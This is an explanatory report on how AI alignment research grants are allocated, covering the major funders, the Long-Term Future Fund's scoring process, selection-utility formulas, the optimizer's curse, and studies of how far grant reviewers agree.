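# How much better evaluation could improve the allocation of alignment research funding

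## How alignment research grants are chosen

The AI Security Institute, a UK government body, describes AI alignment research in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* as the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, without harmful side effects and with humans still able to oversee and correct them. The institute adds that methods that work on today's models may stop working on stronger ones.

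Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic fund their own alignment teams. Elsewhere, much of the work depends on grants from a few philanthropists and, on a smaller scale, from governments. Grantmakers have to guess which projects will prove valuable, often years before anyone can check. Nobody knows how much more the same money would achieve with better guesses, though researchers who study science funding have measured several of the factors involved.

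### Who pays

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest funder. It mostly gives away the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna, through their foundation Good Ventures. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) puts Coefficient's AI giving at $409 million across 232 grants in 2025, and at about $1 billion in 2026. The bulletin is a digest, last updated on 1 November, from Manifund, a platform that also makes small grants. Luke Muehlhauser, who runs one of Coefficient's AI teams, also forecast in May that Good Ventures alone would make around $1 billion in AI grants, writing as lukeprog (2026) in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*.

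The table gives Manifund's figures for the larger funders and for one small fund that matters later.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | How projects reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1B | Mostly its own research, plus some open calls |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | No application route |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | Its own research, with occasional calls |
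| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | Its own research; it answers few proposals |
| Astralis Foundation | not given | $100M | No unsolicited requests |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M | Applications, judged in rounds |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M | Applications, judged in rounds |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15M | $40M | No general applications |
| Transformative AI Fund (successor to the Long-Term Future Fund) | $1.2M | $4M | Applications at any time |

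These figures are best guesses from public information, and they count some money twice because funders give to one another. They also cover AI safety as a whole, including policy work and training programmes. Coefficient says it committed $351 million in 2025 to technical safety, security and building up the field, so alignment research itself got less than that.

The main government scheme is the Alignment Project, which the AI Security Institute runs with money from several governments, charities and companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. In February 2026 the institute announced the project's first 60 grants, from a £27 million fund. It had received more than 800 applications, so about one in thirteen succeeded. Staff first assessed every application for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the strength of the team, and kept 101. They then helped those applicants refine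 their plans and budgets before expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals. The institute had promised another round for the summer, but its publication *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely.

Private funding could grow a great deal. Anthropic went public in November 2026, and the company, its founders and many of its staff have promised stock to charity. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, valued the company's charitable fund, its employees' pledges and its match on those pledges at about $144 billion at the closing price of 23 November. The seven founders have also pledged 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offer price, though Anthropic describes those pledges in its filing as voluntary and revocable.

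Very little of this money has reached anyone yet. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). Most of the founders' shares may stay locked for up to a year, and the company has set no timetable for its fund. No one knows how much will go to AI safety, since global health and animal welfare charities are hoping for the same donors. So far, the prospect of this money has mostly affected alignment funders' plans. EA Funds launched the Transformative AI Fund in August partly as a bet that a lot of money is coming and that too few organisations exist to use it.

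### Passive and active grantmaking

Not many people hand out these sums. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimated that 30 to 60 people worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants full-time. Hazell, who had just left Coefficient, spent twenty minutes on the estimate and called it low-confidence. It may already be out of date: by November Manifund counted 43 people on Coefficient's AI-focused grant teams alone. Either way, a single grantmaker answers for tens of millions of dollars a year. Muehlhauser told applicants for such jobs that they would probably move more than $30 million in their first year. (Whether funders should hire more of these people or just investigate less is a matter of dispute.)

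Hazell divides grantmaking into passive and active. In passive grantmaking, the funder judges the proposals it receives. The answer is rarely a simple yes or no, because the grantmaker can ask for a different budget or make the second half of the money depend on milestones. In active grantmaking, the funder finds a gap in the field, designs a project to fill it and looks for someone to run it. Coefficient has been moving towards active grantmaking, and closed an open call for AI governance proposals partly to free up staff for it.

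Evaluation is easiest to study in passive grantmaking, which leaves a record of proposals, scores and decisions. But passive grantmaking seems to account for a small part of the money. The funders on Manifund's full list that take general applications expect to give about $140 million in total in 2026, under 8% of the roughly $1.85 billion expected from the whole list. Coefficient's open calls raise that share by an unknown amount.

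Active grantmakers also guess, but earlier, when they choose which gap to fill and which founder to back. They have no rejected proposals to compare their choices with, so it is hard to tell how well they choose. Aaron Scher, commenting on Luke Muehlhauser's post, wrote that he had not seen evidence that would justify confidence in active grantmaking. Muehlhauser thinks it has been a strong success so far.

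### One application, start to finish

The Long-Term Future Fund made small grants from 2017 to 2026, in its later years mostly for work on AI risk. It described its procedure in *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?*, published in August 2023. Between March 2022 and March 2023, it received 878 applications and funded 263 of them (30%). These grants totaled about $9.1 million, an average of $34,600 each.

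In one of the fund's hypothetical but representative cases, a gifted recent Master's graduate in machine learning asks for $75,000 to spend nine months working with a senior researcher on safety evaluations. The fund assigns the application to a lead investigator, who weighs its benefits, drawbacks and cost and gives it a score from −5 to +5. Other fund managers may add their own scores. If the average is above the funding threshold, the applicant gets the money.

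Suppose that three managers score this proposal 3, 3 and 2, for an average of about 2.7. The graduate would have got the grant before November 2022, when the threshold was 2.0, and from then until July 2023, when it was 2.5. By August 2023 the threshold was 2.9, and the same proposal with the same scores would have been rejected. Donations were unusually low by then, and applications had become more numerous and better.

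The fund's managers mostly used these scores to estimate how likely an application was to clear the threshold. They didn't explicitly track its expected value for money, so a 4 doesn't mean twice the value of a 2. They also scored clearly good and clearly bad applications less precisely, so anyone who later compares the scores with results will be working with rough numbers except near the threshold.

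Applications at that threshold varied widely. In November 2024 the Long-Term Future Fund published disguised versions of applications it had narrowly accepted or rejected. The smallest was for $6,000, for someone with a full-time industry job to spend weekends replacing parts of a language model with readable programs. The largest was for $175,000, for three years of doctoral work on predicting the behaviour of AI systems.

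The Long-Term Future Fund closed in August 2026, having made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million. In early 2025 it had tried returning from rolling decisions to fixed rounds, in part to reset its threshold, and by Manifund's count it made only 20 grants that year. According to the fund's *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, it closed because its managers had other work they thought more valuable, many other funders had entered the field, and the unusual grants the managers liked best created legal trouble for the charity that housed the fund.

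About a quarter of the remaining money, or about $0.9 million, went to start the Transformative AI Fund, which has full-time staff and typically makes grants of less than $150,000. Most of the rest was to go through Lightcone Commons, a new platform that uses a different method, the S-Process, first built for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Each evaluator ranks the projects by priority. Each funder then decides how much weight to give each evaluator, and funders who want the same project split its cost. The S-Process doesn't require a fixed threshold, because projects receive money in order of priority until it runs out.

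Caleb Parikh, who led the old fund, did not want to give its name to the new team because its record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people. Giving What We Can, which assesses funds for donors, likewise decided in *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* that its assessment of the old fund could not substitute for an assessment of the new one.

### Four terms

The threshold in the case of the Master's graduate is a *funding bar*, the lowest expected value per dollar, or the lowest score, at which a funder will still approve a grant. A much smaller fund might have ten applications, all asking for the same amount, and enough money for three. If the average scores are 4.1, 3.6, 2.8, 2.7 and 2.5, and the other five are below 1, the bar is 2.8.

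The applications at 2.8, 2.7 and 2.5 are *marginal proposals*, meaning that their expected value is so close to the bar that a small change in judgement or budget would decide whether they get funded. Another day spent evaluating the application at 2.7 might therefore change the decision, but another day on the one at 4.1 probably wouldn't.

Suppose a second group of managers scores the same ten proposals without seeing the first group's scores. *Reliability* is the extent to which the two sets of scores agree. More exactly, it is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the proposals, rather than differences between scorers or chance. If the second group gives a 3.5 to the proposal that first got a 2.5, and a 1.9 to the one that got a 3.6, reliability is low, and which applicants get funded depends heavily on who scored their proposals.

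*Predictive validity* is the correlation between the scores and the value of the research that follows. To measure it, the fund would wait, say, five years and compare each project's initial score with what the project produced. It would also want to know what became of the seven projects it turned down, but most of those may never have happened. High reliability doesn't guarantee high validity. Both groups might agree almost perfectly because they favour applicants with famous mentors, even if the mentors make no difference to the work.

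### Why alignment is hard to judge

Measuring validity requires a way to judge how valuable a finished project was, and the alignment field has not agreed on one. The systems that worry funders most do not exist yet, so nobody can test a method on them. Academic success is a doubtful substitute. One of the fund's made-up cases from 2023 involves a student who needs $2,000 to present an alignment paper at a prestigious conference. The managers rank the request near the bottom because they don't think the research matters much.

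Experts who know a project well also disagree about it. The Long-Term Future Fund described a common kind of application near its funding bar, in which a fairly prominent safety researcher is excited about a student's project but the fund's managers and advisers are not. Later events may not settle who was right if the two sides disagree about where the danger from AI lies.

Results are also slow to appear. Hazell quotes Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, on a $250,000 grant made in 2019 to a side project of some students connected with Stanford. The project had no permanent full-time staff, and its first cohort had five fellows. It became MATS, a training programme that now takes around 100 people at a time and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. Anyone checking on the grant after a year or two would have seen little of this. But Berger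 chose the example because it succeeded, so we can't learn from it how many student projects looked just as promising in 2019 and failed.

EA Funds expects most of its early-stage grants to return little or nothing, and a rare large success to make up for all the others. If that is right, a fund that makes 20 grants a year could wait a long time for a result that shows whether its managers choose well.

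Finally, some projects may do harm. Research that makes a model easier to steer can also make it more useful, which can speed up the development of dangerous systems, and a weak safety method can give its users false confidence. The Long-Term Future Fund's scale included negative scores, and its managers said they would never fund work they expected to be harmful on balance, however much money they had. It can be hard to tell which work is harmful, even afterwards. Coefficient once made a grant to OpenAI that one commenter under Muehlhauser's post called "fairly terrible" in hindsight.

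In 2026 the organisers of the Survival and Flourishing Fund set up a panel of nine outside participants to advise on grants whose likely effects were in dispute. They sent the panel 30 to 35 proposed grants; the fund's main round that year ended with 115 recommendations. The panel could give a positive or negative opinion or abstain, but it had no power to decide.

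## How accuracy turns into value

Better judgement helps a fund only when it changes which proposals get money. The gain depends on how many proposals the fund can turn down and how much they differ in value. Psychologists worked out how to calculate this gain in the 1940s for employers who chose staff by aptitude test, and the same method applies to grants with little change.

### The selection formula

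In this example, a fund's applicants all ask for the same amount. A proposal's value is the good the project would really do, which nobody can see when the fund decides. The values of all the proposals have average μ and standard deviation σ, the usual measure of how widely they spread. The fund sees only scores. Subtracting the average score and dividing by the scores' standard deviation puts them on a common scale, where a proposal with an average score gets 0 and one whose score is one standard deviation above average gets 1.

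Predictive validity, r, is the correlation between scores and true values. If the relationship between them is a straight line, a proposal with a standardised score of x has an expected value of μ + r × σ × x. When r is 0.3, for example, a proposal with a score of 1 is worth on average only 0.3σ more than a typical proposal. To get the average for everything the fund accepts, replace x with the mean score of the accepted proposals, i:

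average value of funded proposals = μ + r × i × σ

The value of i depends on the selection rate, p. If the scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) and the fund accepts proposals from the top down, i is the height of the curve at the cut-off score, divided by p. At a selection rate of 30%, the cut-off is 0.52, the height there is 0.348 and i is about 1.16. At 10%, i is about 1.76.

The Long-Term Future Fund accepted 30% of its applications in the year to March 2023. Nobody knows its r, but if it was 0.3, the funded applications were worth 0.35σ more, on average, than applications chosen at random from the same pool. If r was 0.6, they were worth 0.70σ more.

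*The Utility of Selection for Military and Civilian Jobs* (Zeidner and Johnson, 1989) traces the formula to two papers by the psychologist Hubert Brogden, from 1946 and 1949. Cronbach and Gleser reached an equivalent result in their 1965 book *Psychological Tests and Personnel Decisions*, though they counted the gain per applicant and Brogden counted it per person hired. The formula requires only the straight-line relationship, and assuming a bell curve makes i easier to calculate.

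Brogden's result also changed how psychologists read a correlation. Perfect selection has an r of 1 and a gain of i × σ, so a test with an r of 0.5 delivers half the gain of perfect selection. Before Brogden, many psychologists squared r to get the share of variance that a test explains, which is 25% for this test. On another popular index, the same test was only 13% better than chance. Reviewers with an r of 0.3 likewise capture 30% of the possible gain, though their scores explain only 9% of the variance in value.

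The percentage by which a fund's grants improve depends on μ as well. If the average proposal is worth nothing, doubling r from 0.3 to 0.6 doubles what the fund achieves. If the average proposal is worth 1σ, the same improvement raises the funded average by 26%, from 1.35σ to 1.70σ. If it is worth 2σ, the rise is 15%. So anyone who thinks most alignment proposals are fairly good, and fairly similar, should expect much less from better evaluation than someone who thinks most are worthless.

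### When accuracy buys little

A fund that accepts everything has an i of zero, so its scores make no difference. At a selection rate of 90%, i is 0.20, and doubling r from 0.3 to 0.6 adds only 0.06σ to the average value of a grant. The gain also disappears as σ approaches zero, because it doesn't matter which of several equally good projects the fund picks.

Liu and Chamberlain (2019), in *What is the value of experimentation & measurement?*, derived the same kind of formula for companies choosing among possible projects. They applied it to figures from 6,700 experiments by online shops and found that the gain from better measurement fell as a company took on more of the projects. A company that takes on more projects runs out of outstanding ones and has to choose among middling ones, which have many substitutes of similar value.

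Small changes in the inputs can also produce very different answers. In the 1980s the psychologist John Hunter estimated, for the US Department of Labor, that employers could gain about $80 billion a year if the public employment service referred applicants by test score. Hunter assumed an r of 0.5, a standard deviation in workers' output equal to 40% of wages, and a selection rate of 10%. Together, these assumptions give a gain of about 35% of wages.

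*Evaluation of Economic Claims*, by a committee of the US National Academies, checked the claim of an $80 billion gain. The committee set r at 0.2, partly because many employers already had some way of choosing, and put the standard deviation at 20% of wages. The gain then fell to 5.6% if employers selected one applicant in six, and to 0.8% if nine in ten applicants eventually found work somewhere. The committee thought $1.5 billion to $10 billion was more plausible than $80 billion. Even that was not a gain to the whole economy, because a good worker hired by one firm is lost to another.

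Alignment funders already have ways of choosing projects, so the value of a better method depends on how much it improves on them. *Utility Analysis* (Cabrera and Raju, 2001) gives the gain from replacing one procedure with another as (r₂ − r₁) × i × σ, less the extra cost. If another funder would have supported a strong project anyway, the fund that spots it first adds little, however good its record looks. For the field as a whole, the relevant selection rate is the share of proposals that get money from any funder, which is higher than the rate at any single fund.

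A real improvement may also be hard to notice. Suppose two funds each choose 20 proposals from separate but similar piles of 67, and one fund's evaluations have an r of 0.3 while the other's have an r of 0.6. Even with perfect measurements of every project's value afterwards, the less accurate fund's projects would be worth more in total about one time in eight.

### From agreement to accuracy

Reliability sets a limit on r and is much easier to measure than r, because measuring it requires only several scores for each proposal.

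Think of one reviewer's score as the sum of two parts. The common part is the average score the proposal would get from a very large number of similar reviewers. The rest is individual error, from the reviewer's tastes, mood or misreadings. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variance in scores that comes from the common part. For single reviewers at the Austrian Science Fund it was 0.26, one of several low figures that Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) cite in *Why do reviewers disagree?*

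When a fund averages several scores, the individual errors partly cancel and the common part remains. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of k reviewers:

reliability = k × ICC / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC)

With an ICC of 0.26, the average score from three reviewers has a reliability of 0.78 / 1.52, or about 0.51. Reaching 0.75, a common standard for good reliability, would take nine such reviewers.

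Reviewers' individual errors are unrelated to a project's value, so the correlation between scores and value (r) can't exceed the correlation between scores and the component that reviewers share. That second correlation is the square root of the scores' reliability, so the maximum r for the average of three Austrian reviewers is about 0.72.

Real validity will be lower if the reviewers also share errors. In one hypothetical case, 10% of the variance in a single reviewer's scores reflects true value, 16% reflects errors that all the reviewers share, and 74% is individual error. The ICC is still 0.26, because it counts the 10% and the 16% together. The last column of the table shows r for this case.

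| Reviewers averaged | Reliability | Ceiling on r | r with the shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.51 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.55 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.62 |

Shared errors do harm only when they favour some proposals over others. If every reviewer scores every proposal one point too high, the ranking stays the same, and in Liu and Chamberlain's equations a constant bias drops out. But reviewers who all expect the danger from AI to come from deliberate deception may all mark down work on accidents. If they are wrong about the danger, they will agree with one another and fund the wrong projects. Hesselberg and colleagues warn that very high agreement could even mean that reviewers are too alike to catch each other's mistakes.

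Adding more reviewers of the same kind can't remove errors that they all share. A fund that already averages three reviewers with an ICC of 0.26 could raise r by at most 40% by adding similar reviewers, whatever its current r. To do better, it needs reviewers who make different mistakes, or a different sort of evidence, such as a small trial of the work. Even then, two uncorrelated scores with validities of 0.3 and 0.4 have a combined validity of at most 0.5, which is less than their sum.

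A similar limit applies to studies that check scores against results. According to *Procedures in employment psychology*, an early manual on testing job applicants, the observed correlation can't exceed the square root of the reliability of the scores times the reliability of the measure of results. If both reliabilities are 0.51, the highest correlation a study could expect to find is 0.51. A weak correlation may therefore be partly due to an unreliable measure of results.

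Reliability also determines how often a fund would choose the wrong proposals even if its reviewers shared no errors. In *Assessing Quality of Selection Procedures*, Bartoš and Martinková (2022) analyzed 2,076 proposals to the US National Institutes of Health, with about 2.8 reviewers per proposal and a selection rate of 18%. They estimated that around 40% of the funded proposals did not belong in the true top 18%. This is a best case because the calculation treats the reviewers' common view as correct.

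Forty per cent sounds terrible, but the same assumptions put r at about 0.77, so the reviewers would still capture 77% of the gain from perfect selection. Most of the mistakes swap one proposal near the cut-off for another that is almost as good. (This is a result for bell-shaped values. If a few projects are worth far more than the rest, missing one of them costs much more.)

### When a few projects hold most of the value

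EA Funds expects rare successes to make up for all its other early-stage grants, which wouldn't happen if the value of grants followed a bell curve. A common way to describe a distribution with such a *heavy tail* is to assume that the logarithm of value follows a bell curve, with standard deviation s. When s is 1, a proposal that beats 84% of the others is worth 2.7 times as much as the median one. When s is 2, it is worth 7.4 times as much, and the best 2.3% of proposals hold half of all the value.

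Let r now be the correlation between the score and the logarithm of value, and z the cut-off score (0.52 for a selection rate of 30%). To find what the fund gets, imagine dividing all the value in the pile into equal units and labelling each unit with the score of the proposal it belongs to. The labels also follow a bell curve, but it sits higher than the curve for proposals by r × s, because valuable proposals tend to have better scores and contribute more units. The fund captures every unit with a label above z. That share is Φ(r × s − z), where Φ(x) stands for the part of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Since the fund paid for a share p of the proposals,

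average value of funded proposals / average value of all proposals = Φ(r × s − z) / p

If r is zero, the ratio is 1, the same as for a random draw. The next table gives the ratio for two selection rates and two levels of accuracy.

| s | 30% funded, r = 0.3 | 30% funded, r = 0.6 | Gain | 10% funded, r = 0.3 | 10% funded, r = 0.6 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.18 | 1.37 | 16% | 1.29 | 1.63 | 27% |
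| 1 | 1.37 | 1.77 | 29% | 1.63 | 2.48 | 52% |
| 2 | 1.77 | 2.50 | 42% | 2.48 | 4.67 | 89% |
| 3 | 2.15 | 3.00 | 39% | 3.51 | 6.98 | 99% |

A heavier tail generally makes accuracy more valuable, especially to a selective fund. But a fund that accepts 30% of proposals can't do better than 3.33 times the average, because at that point the proposals it accepts contain all the value. When s is 3, even weak reviewers get the fund most of the way to that limit, so doubling their accuracy adds a slightly smaller percentage than when s is 2.

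Much of the extra gain from better measurement under a heavy tail comes from the wider spread that usually accompanies it. Liu and Chamberlain compared the bell curve with a heavy-tailed alternative in 840 simulation runs, using the heavier tail for both the true values and the errors. The gain from better measurement was 30% larger on average with the heavier tail, but only 7% larger when they rescaled the heavy-tailed values and errors to have the same variance as the bell curves.

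It matters in practice whether the errors have a heavy tail as well. *Too Much Good News is Bad News* (2024) reviews the case in which errors have fatter tails than the true values. An extreme score is then more likely to come from a large error than from a high true value, so a sensible judge discounts it. Whether alignment reviewers make errors of this kind is an open question, but proposals commonly get one ecstatic review and two lukewarm ones. The formula for heavy-tailed values leaves out this case because it assumes that a higher score always means a higher expected true value.

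It also leaves out harm, because only positive values have logarithms. If some projects would do serious damage, reviewers who can spot them are worth more than the table suggests.

Heavy tails also make accuracy harder to measure. Suppose s is 2 and the scores have a correlation of 0.6 with the logarithm of value. Their correlation with value itself is only about 0.16, because bell-shaped scores have no outliers as extreme as the few enormous successes. A researcher who found 0.16 might conclude that the reviewers were nearly useless. Yet if the reviewers selected 30% of proposals, their choices would be worth two and a half times as much as a random selection. Among 67 proposals, three or four would typically account for half the value, so a single year's results could make a fund look much better or worse than it is.

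### Why funded projects disappoint

A fund that chooses well should still expect its grants to do worse than their scores promised. Suppose that reviewers estimate value directly, and that each estimate is the true value plus an independent error. Proposals with high estimates tend to be good, but they also tend to be ones whose errors were flattering. With bell-shaped values and errors, a proposal's expected value is

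μ + r² × (estimate − μ)

If the average proposal is worth 100 and reviewers put one at 300, its expected value is 172 when r is 0.6, but only 118 when r is 0.3. This is regression toward the mean. It means that the option with the highest estimate tends to be worth less than its estimate, a disappointment that Smith and Winkler (2006) named in *The Optimizer's Curse*. In one of their examples, quoted on the Effective Altruism Forum's page *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth exactly zero. If the estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected the paper's figures and confirmed that the disappointment shrinks when the true values lie further apart.

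The formula implies that when a fund reduces its evaluation errors, its estimates of its own grants fall even though its choices improve. At a selection rate of 30% and an r of 0.3, the funded proposals look 3.9σ better than average but are really 0.35σ better. If smaller errors raise r to 0.6, the funded proposals look only 1.9σ better but are really 0.70σ better. Liu and Chamberlain call it a common pitfall to mistake this fall in estimates for a fall in value.

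The same thing happens when a funder looks back and identifies its successes with an imperfect measure. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) derives the result for citations. If each paper's citation score is its true worth plus an independent error, and the score correlates at 0.5 with true worth, then the true worth of the most cited paper in a group is on average only a quarter as far above the mean as its score is.

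Inflated estimates need not lead to bad choices. *Valuing Winners* (2026) shows this for experiments that compare several treatments, where the loss from picking the wrong one depends only on which treatment is picked, however inaccurate its estimate. If every proposal's estimate has errors of the same size, correcting them all leaves the ranking unchanged. The correction matters when a fund compares a grant with something other than the proposals under review, such as keeping the money for next year, or when it requires grants to meet a fixed minimum value.

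Inaccurate estimates can lead a fund to accept harmful projects. Suppose a project would do 1 unit of harm, the error in its estimate has a standard deviation of 1, and the fund accepts anything with an estimate above zero. The fund would accept the project about 16% of the time. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), which analyses AI systems that choose among changes to themselves, calculates that in such a case the estimate for an accepted project is too high by 1.53 units on average. If the project can apply to five such funds that judge independently, the chance that at least one accepts it is 58%.

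The ranking itself can go wrong when some estimates are much noisier than others. *Reward Selection with Noisy Observations* (Azizzadenesheli, Dang and colleagues, 2023) proves that choosing the highest estimate can then do arbitrarily badly compared with the best rule, and so can simply penalizing each estimate in proportion to its noise.

Alignment funders face this problem whenever they compare a routine project with a speculative one. Suppose proposals of both kinds are worth 100 on average, with a standard deviation of 40. Reviewers put the routine project at 150, with an error of about 20, and the speculative one at 200, with an error of about 80. After the correction, the routine project is worth 140 and the speculative one 120, so the fund should prefer the routine project. But speculative projects may differ more in their true value. If their standard deviation is 80, the speculative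 project is worth 150 and the fund should prefer it.

Smith and Winkler recommend corrections of this kind, which they call "disciplined skepticism". The forum post *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* objects that such corrections are often unrealistic for funding decisions, where people understand the uncertainty poorly and can't honestly put precise probabilities on it. The example supports this objection, because the decision depends on whether the spread is 40 or 80, and no alignment funder has measured it.

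## How far reviewers agree

Reliability limits how accurate a fund's scores can be, and researchers have measured it at many science funders. Hesselberg and colleagues conducted the broadest recent study, gathering 134,991 reviews of 28,573 applications to four Norwegian funders between 2013 and 2024. Most came from the Research Council of Norway, and the rest from the Norwegian Cancer Society, the Kavli Trust and the Foundation Dam. All the reviewers scored applications from 1 (poor) to 7 (excellent).

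Anyone who searches this much data for patterns will find some by chance. *Registered report protocol* (2025) therefore made the study's questions and methods public before the analysis. The results supported only 4 of the study's 15 predictions.

### Why correcting harsh reviewers does little

The analysis covered 89,284 reviews, excluding incomplete records and applications without at least two comparable reviews. The intraclass correlation (ICC) for a single reviewer was 0.18 at Dam, 0.23 at the Research Council, 0.26 at Kavli and 0.29 at the Cancer Society. Applications had three to five reviewers on average, and the ICC for the reviewers' average score was 0.50 to 0.65. To reach 0.75, the funders would have needed 8 to 14 reviewers per application.

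An ICC shows how much reviewers disagree but not why. So the team also measured the gap between each score and the average score for the same application, and looked at what made some gaps larger than others. The mean gap was 0.57 points. Stable differences between reviewers accounted for just 3.1% of the variation, so hardly anyone was habitually further from their colleagues than the rest. Another 24.1% came from the applications, some of which divided reviewers more than others did. The largest share, 55.2%, was residual, which mostly means that it belonged to one reviewer's reading of one application. (Differences between funders made up 17.0%, but this fell to 0.5% when the team left out Kavli, which had only 12 reviewers.)

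Correcting for harsh reviewers would probably do little to reduce disagreement. The 3.1% doesn't quite show this, because it measures the size of disagreements and not their direction. But the team also adjusted every score for its reviewer's usual severity, and the average gap shrank by only 0.009 points, or about 1.5%. Replacing the harsh reviewers with average ones would presumably do no more.

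The remaining disagreement arises because each reviewer is harsh on some applications and generous to others, and reviewers differ on which ones. Some of this probably comes from lasting tastes, such as a preference for theoretical work, and some depends on the day, so the same person might give a different score a week later. The Norwegian data can't separate the two. Their relative size matters because a second reading by the same person would average out the day-to-day variation but not a lasting taste, which only another reviewer could balance.

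Adjusting for reviewers' severity takes almost no work, though, and other funders may gain more from it. In 2008 the statistician Valen Johnson modelled the scores of 18,959 applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and found reviewer biases that affected as many as a quarter of funding decisions. When many proposals score close to the funding cutoff, a small shift in scores can change many funding decisions.

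In Hesselberg's study, hand-picked specialists disagreed about 15% more than general panel members, the largest effect of any factor and the opposite of what the team had expected. Funders may send specialists the hardest cases, or specialists may see more to argue about. Gallo, Sullivan and Glisson (2016), in *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, analysed 1,450 reviews of 725 biomedical applications and found that reviewers scored more harshly the closer a proposal was to their own field. If alignment researchers do the same, a fund that sends one proposal to a specialist and a competing one to a generalist will tend to favour the proposal the generalist reviewed. Correcting for each reviewer's average severity wouldn't fix this, because the same person is a specialist on some proposals and a generalist on others.

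### Single scores and averages

Earlier studies of other funders found similar levels of agreement. *When zero may not be zero* (Erosheva, Martinková and Lee, 2021) collected or calculated most of the figures in the table, apart from the Norwegian and Marie Curie ones. The American Institute of Biological Sciences organises reviews for other funders.

| Funder or organiser | Proposals | ICC, one reviewer | ICC, average score | Reviewers averaged |
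|---|---|---|---|---|
| US National Science Foundation | 150 | 0.18–0.37 | 0.48–0.68 | about 4 |
| Australian Research Council | 2,331 | 0.15–0.17 | 0.44–0.46 | about 4 |
| Austrian Science Fund | 8,329 | 0.26 | 0.50 | 2.8 |
| American Institute of Biological Sciences, 2009–11 | 260 | 0.14–0.41 | 0.25–0.58 | 2 |
| American Institute of Biological Sciences, 2014–17 | 72 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 3 |
| NIH, 2014–16 | 2,076 | 0.34 | 0.61 | 3 |
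| Four Norwegian funders | 24,690 | 0.18–0.29 | 0.50–0.65 | 3.5–4.7 |
| Marie Curie Actions (EU) | 24,897 | about 0.4 | 0.67 | 3 |

The ICC of single reviewers is easy to confuse with the ICC of their average ratings. *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review*, a report on a randomised trial, gives the National Science Foundation's ICC as 0.18 to 0.37 for average ratings. Erosheva's and Hesselberg's teams both treat this range as the ICC of single reviewers, though Hesselberg's puts the lower end at 0.17. An ICC of 0.37 for single reviewers implies 0.70 for the average of four, while an ICC of 0.37 for the average of four implies only 0.13 for a single reviewer.

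The same problem affects the most favourable result in the table, which comes from a European Union scheme for researchers' training and mobility. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* (Pina, Hren and Marušić, 2015) studied proposals from 2007 to 2013. Three reviewers independently scored each proposal from 0 to 100, then met to agree on a final score. For half the proposals, the reviewers' initial scores differed from their mean by an average of 5.4 points or less. The ICC was 0.67, and the paper described agreement as generally high.

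The paper doesn't specify whether 0.67 was for one reviewer or for the average of three, but its other figures suggest the average. Two reviewers' scores for the same proposal on a single criterion, such as scientific quality, had a correlation of only 0.29 to 0.37. Combining the correlations across all the criteria, with equal weights, gives a correlation of about 0.39 between two reviewers' overall scores. The average of three reviewers would then have an ICC of 0.66. So a single Marie Curie reviewer was probably only a little more reliable than one at the NIH.

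The small gaps between reviewers are also weaker evidence of agreement than they seem, because most proposals had similar scores. The final scores averaged 80, with a standard deviation of 11. The problem is clearer at the Foundation Dam, where reviewers had the smallest gaps of the four Norwegian funders but also the lowest ICC, since they gave most applications much the same score.

Pina and colleagues also found that one reviewer's scores on different criteria correlated at roughly 0.6 to 0.7, about twice as high as two reviewers' scores on the same criterion. Reviewers seem to have formed a general impression and then marked each criterion to match. If so, a review form that collects five scores from one person provides much less information than five separate pieces of evidence would.

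Most of the average scores in the table have an ICC between 0.44 and 0.68. The correlation between scores and true value, r, can therefore be at most 0.66 at the low end of that range and 0.82 at the high end.

Disagreement on this scale means that an applicant's result depends partly on who happens to sit on the panel. In *Funding grant proposals for scientific research*, Graves, Barnett and Clarke (2011) used panel members' scores for proposals to Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council to estimate how much the choice of members matters. They repeatedly drew new sets of scores at random from the real ones to simulate panels with slightly different members. Of the proposals that had won funding, 59% lost in some of the draws. Across all the proposals, 9% always won, 29% sometimes won and 61% never did. The 59% includes winners that lost only rarely, so it doesn't mean that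 most of the grants were mistakes.

Chance matters more when there are fewer reviewers. At McGill University, Mayo and colleagues (2006) had 11 reviewers independently rank about 30 applications for clinical research. According to *What works for peer review and decision-making in research funding*, Mayo and colleagues found that the traditional system of two reviewers added a significant element of chance.

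### Agreement among strong proposals

In a well-known experiment, reported in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) recreated the NIH's review process and had 43 scientists review 25 real applications. They found no agreement among reviewers, with a single-reviewer ICC of zero (95% confidence interval 0 to 0.14). They wrote that the outcome seemed to depend more on the reviewer than on the research. Others have since cited the experiment as evidence that peer review is completely arbitrary.

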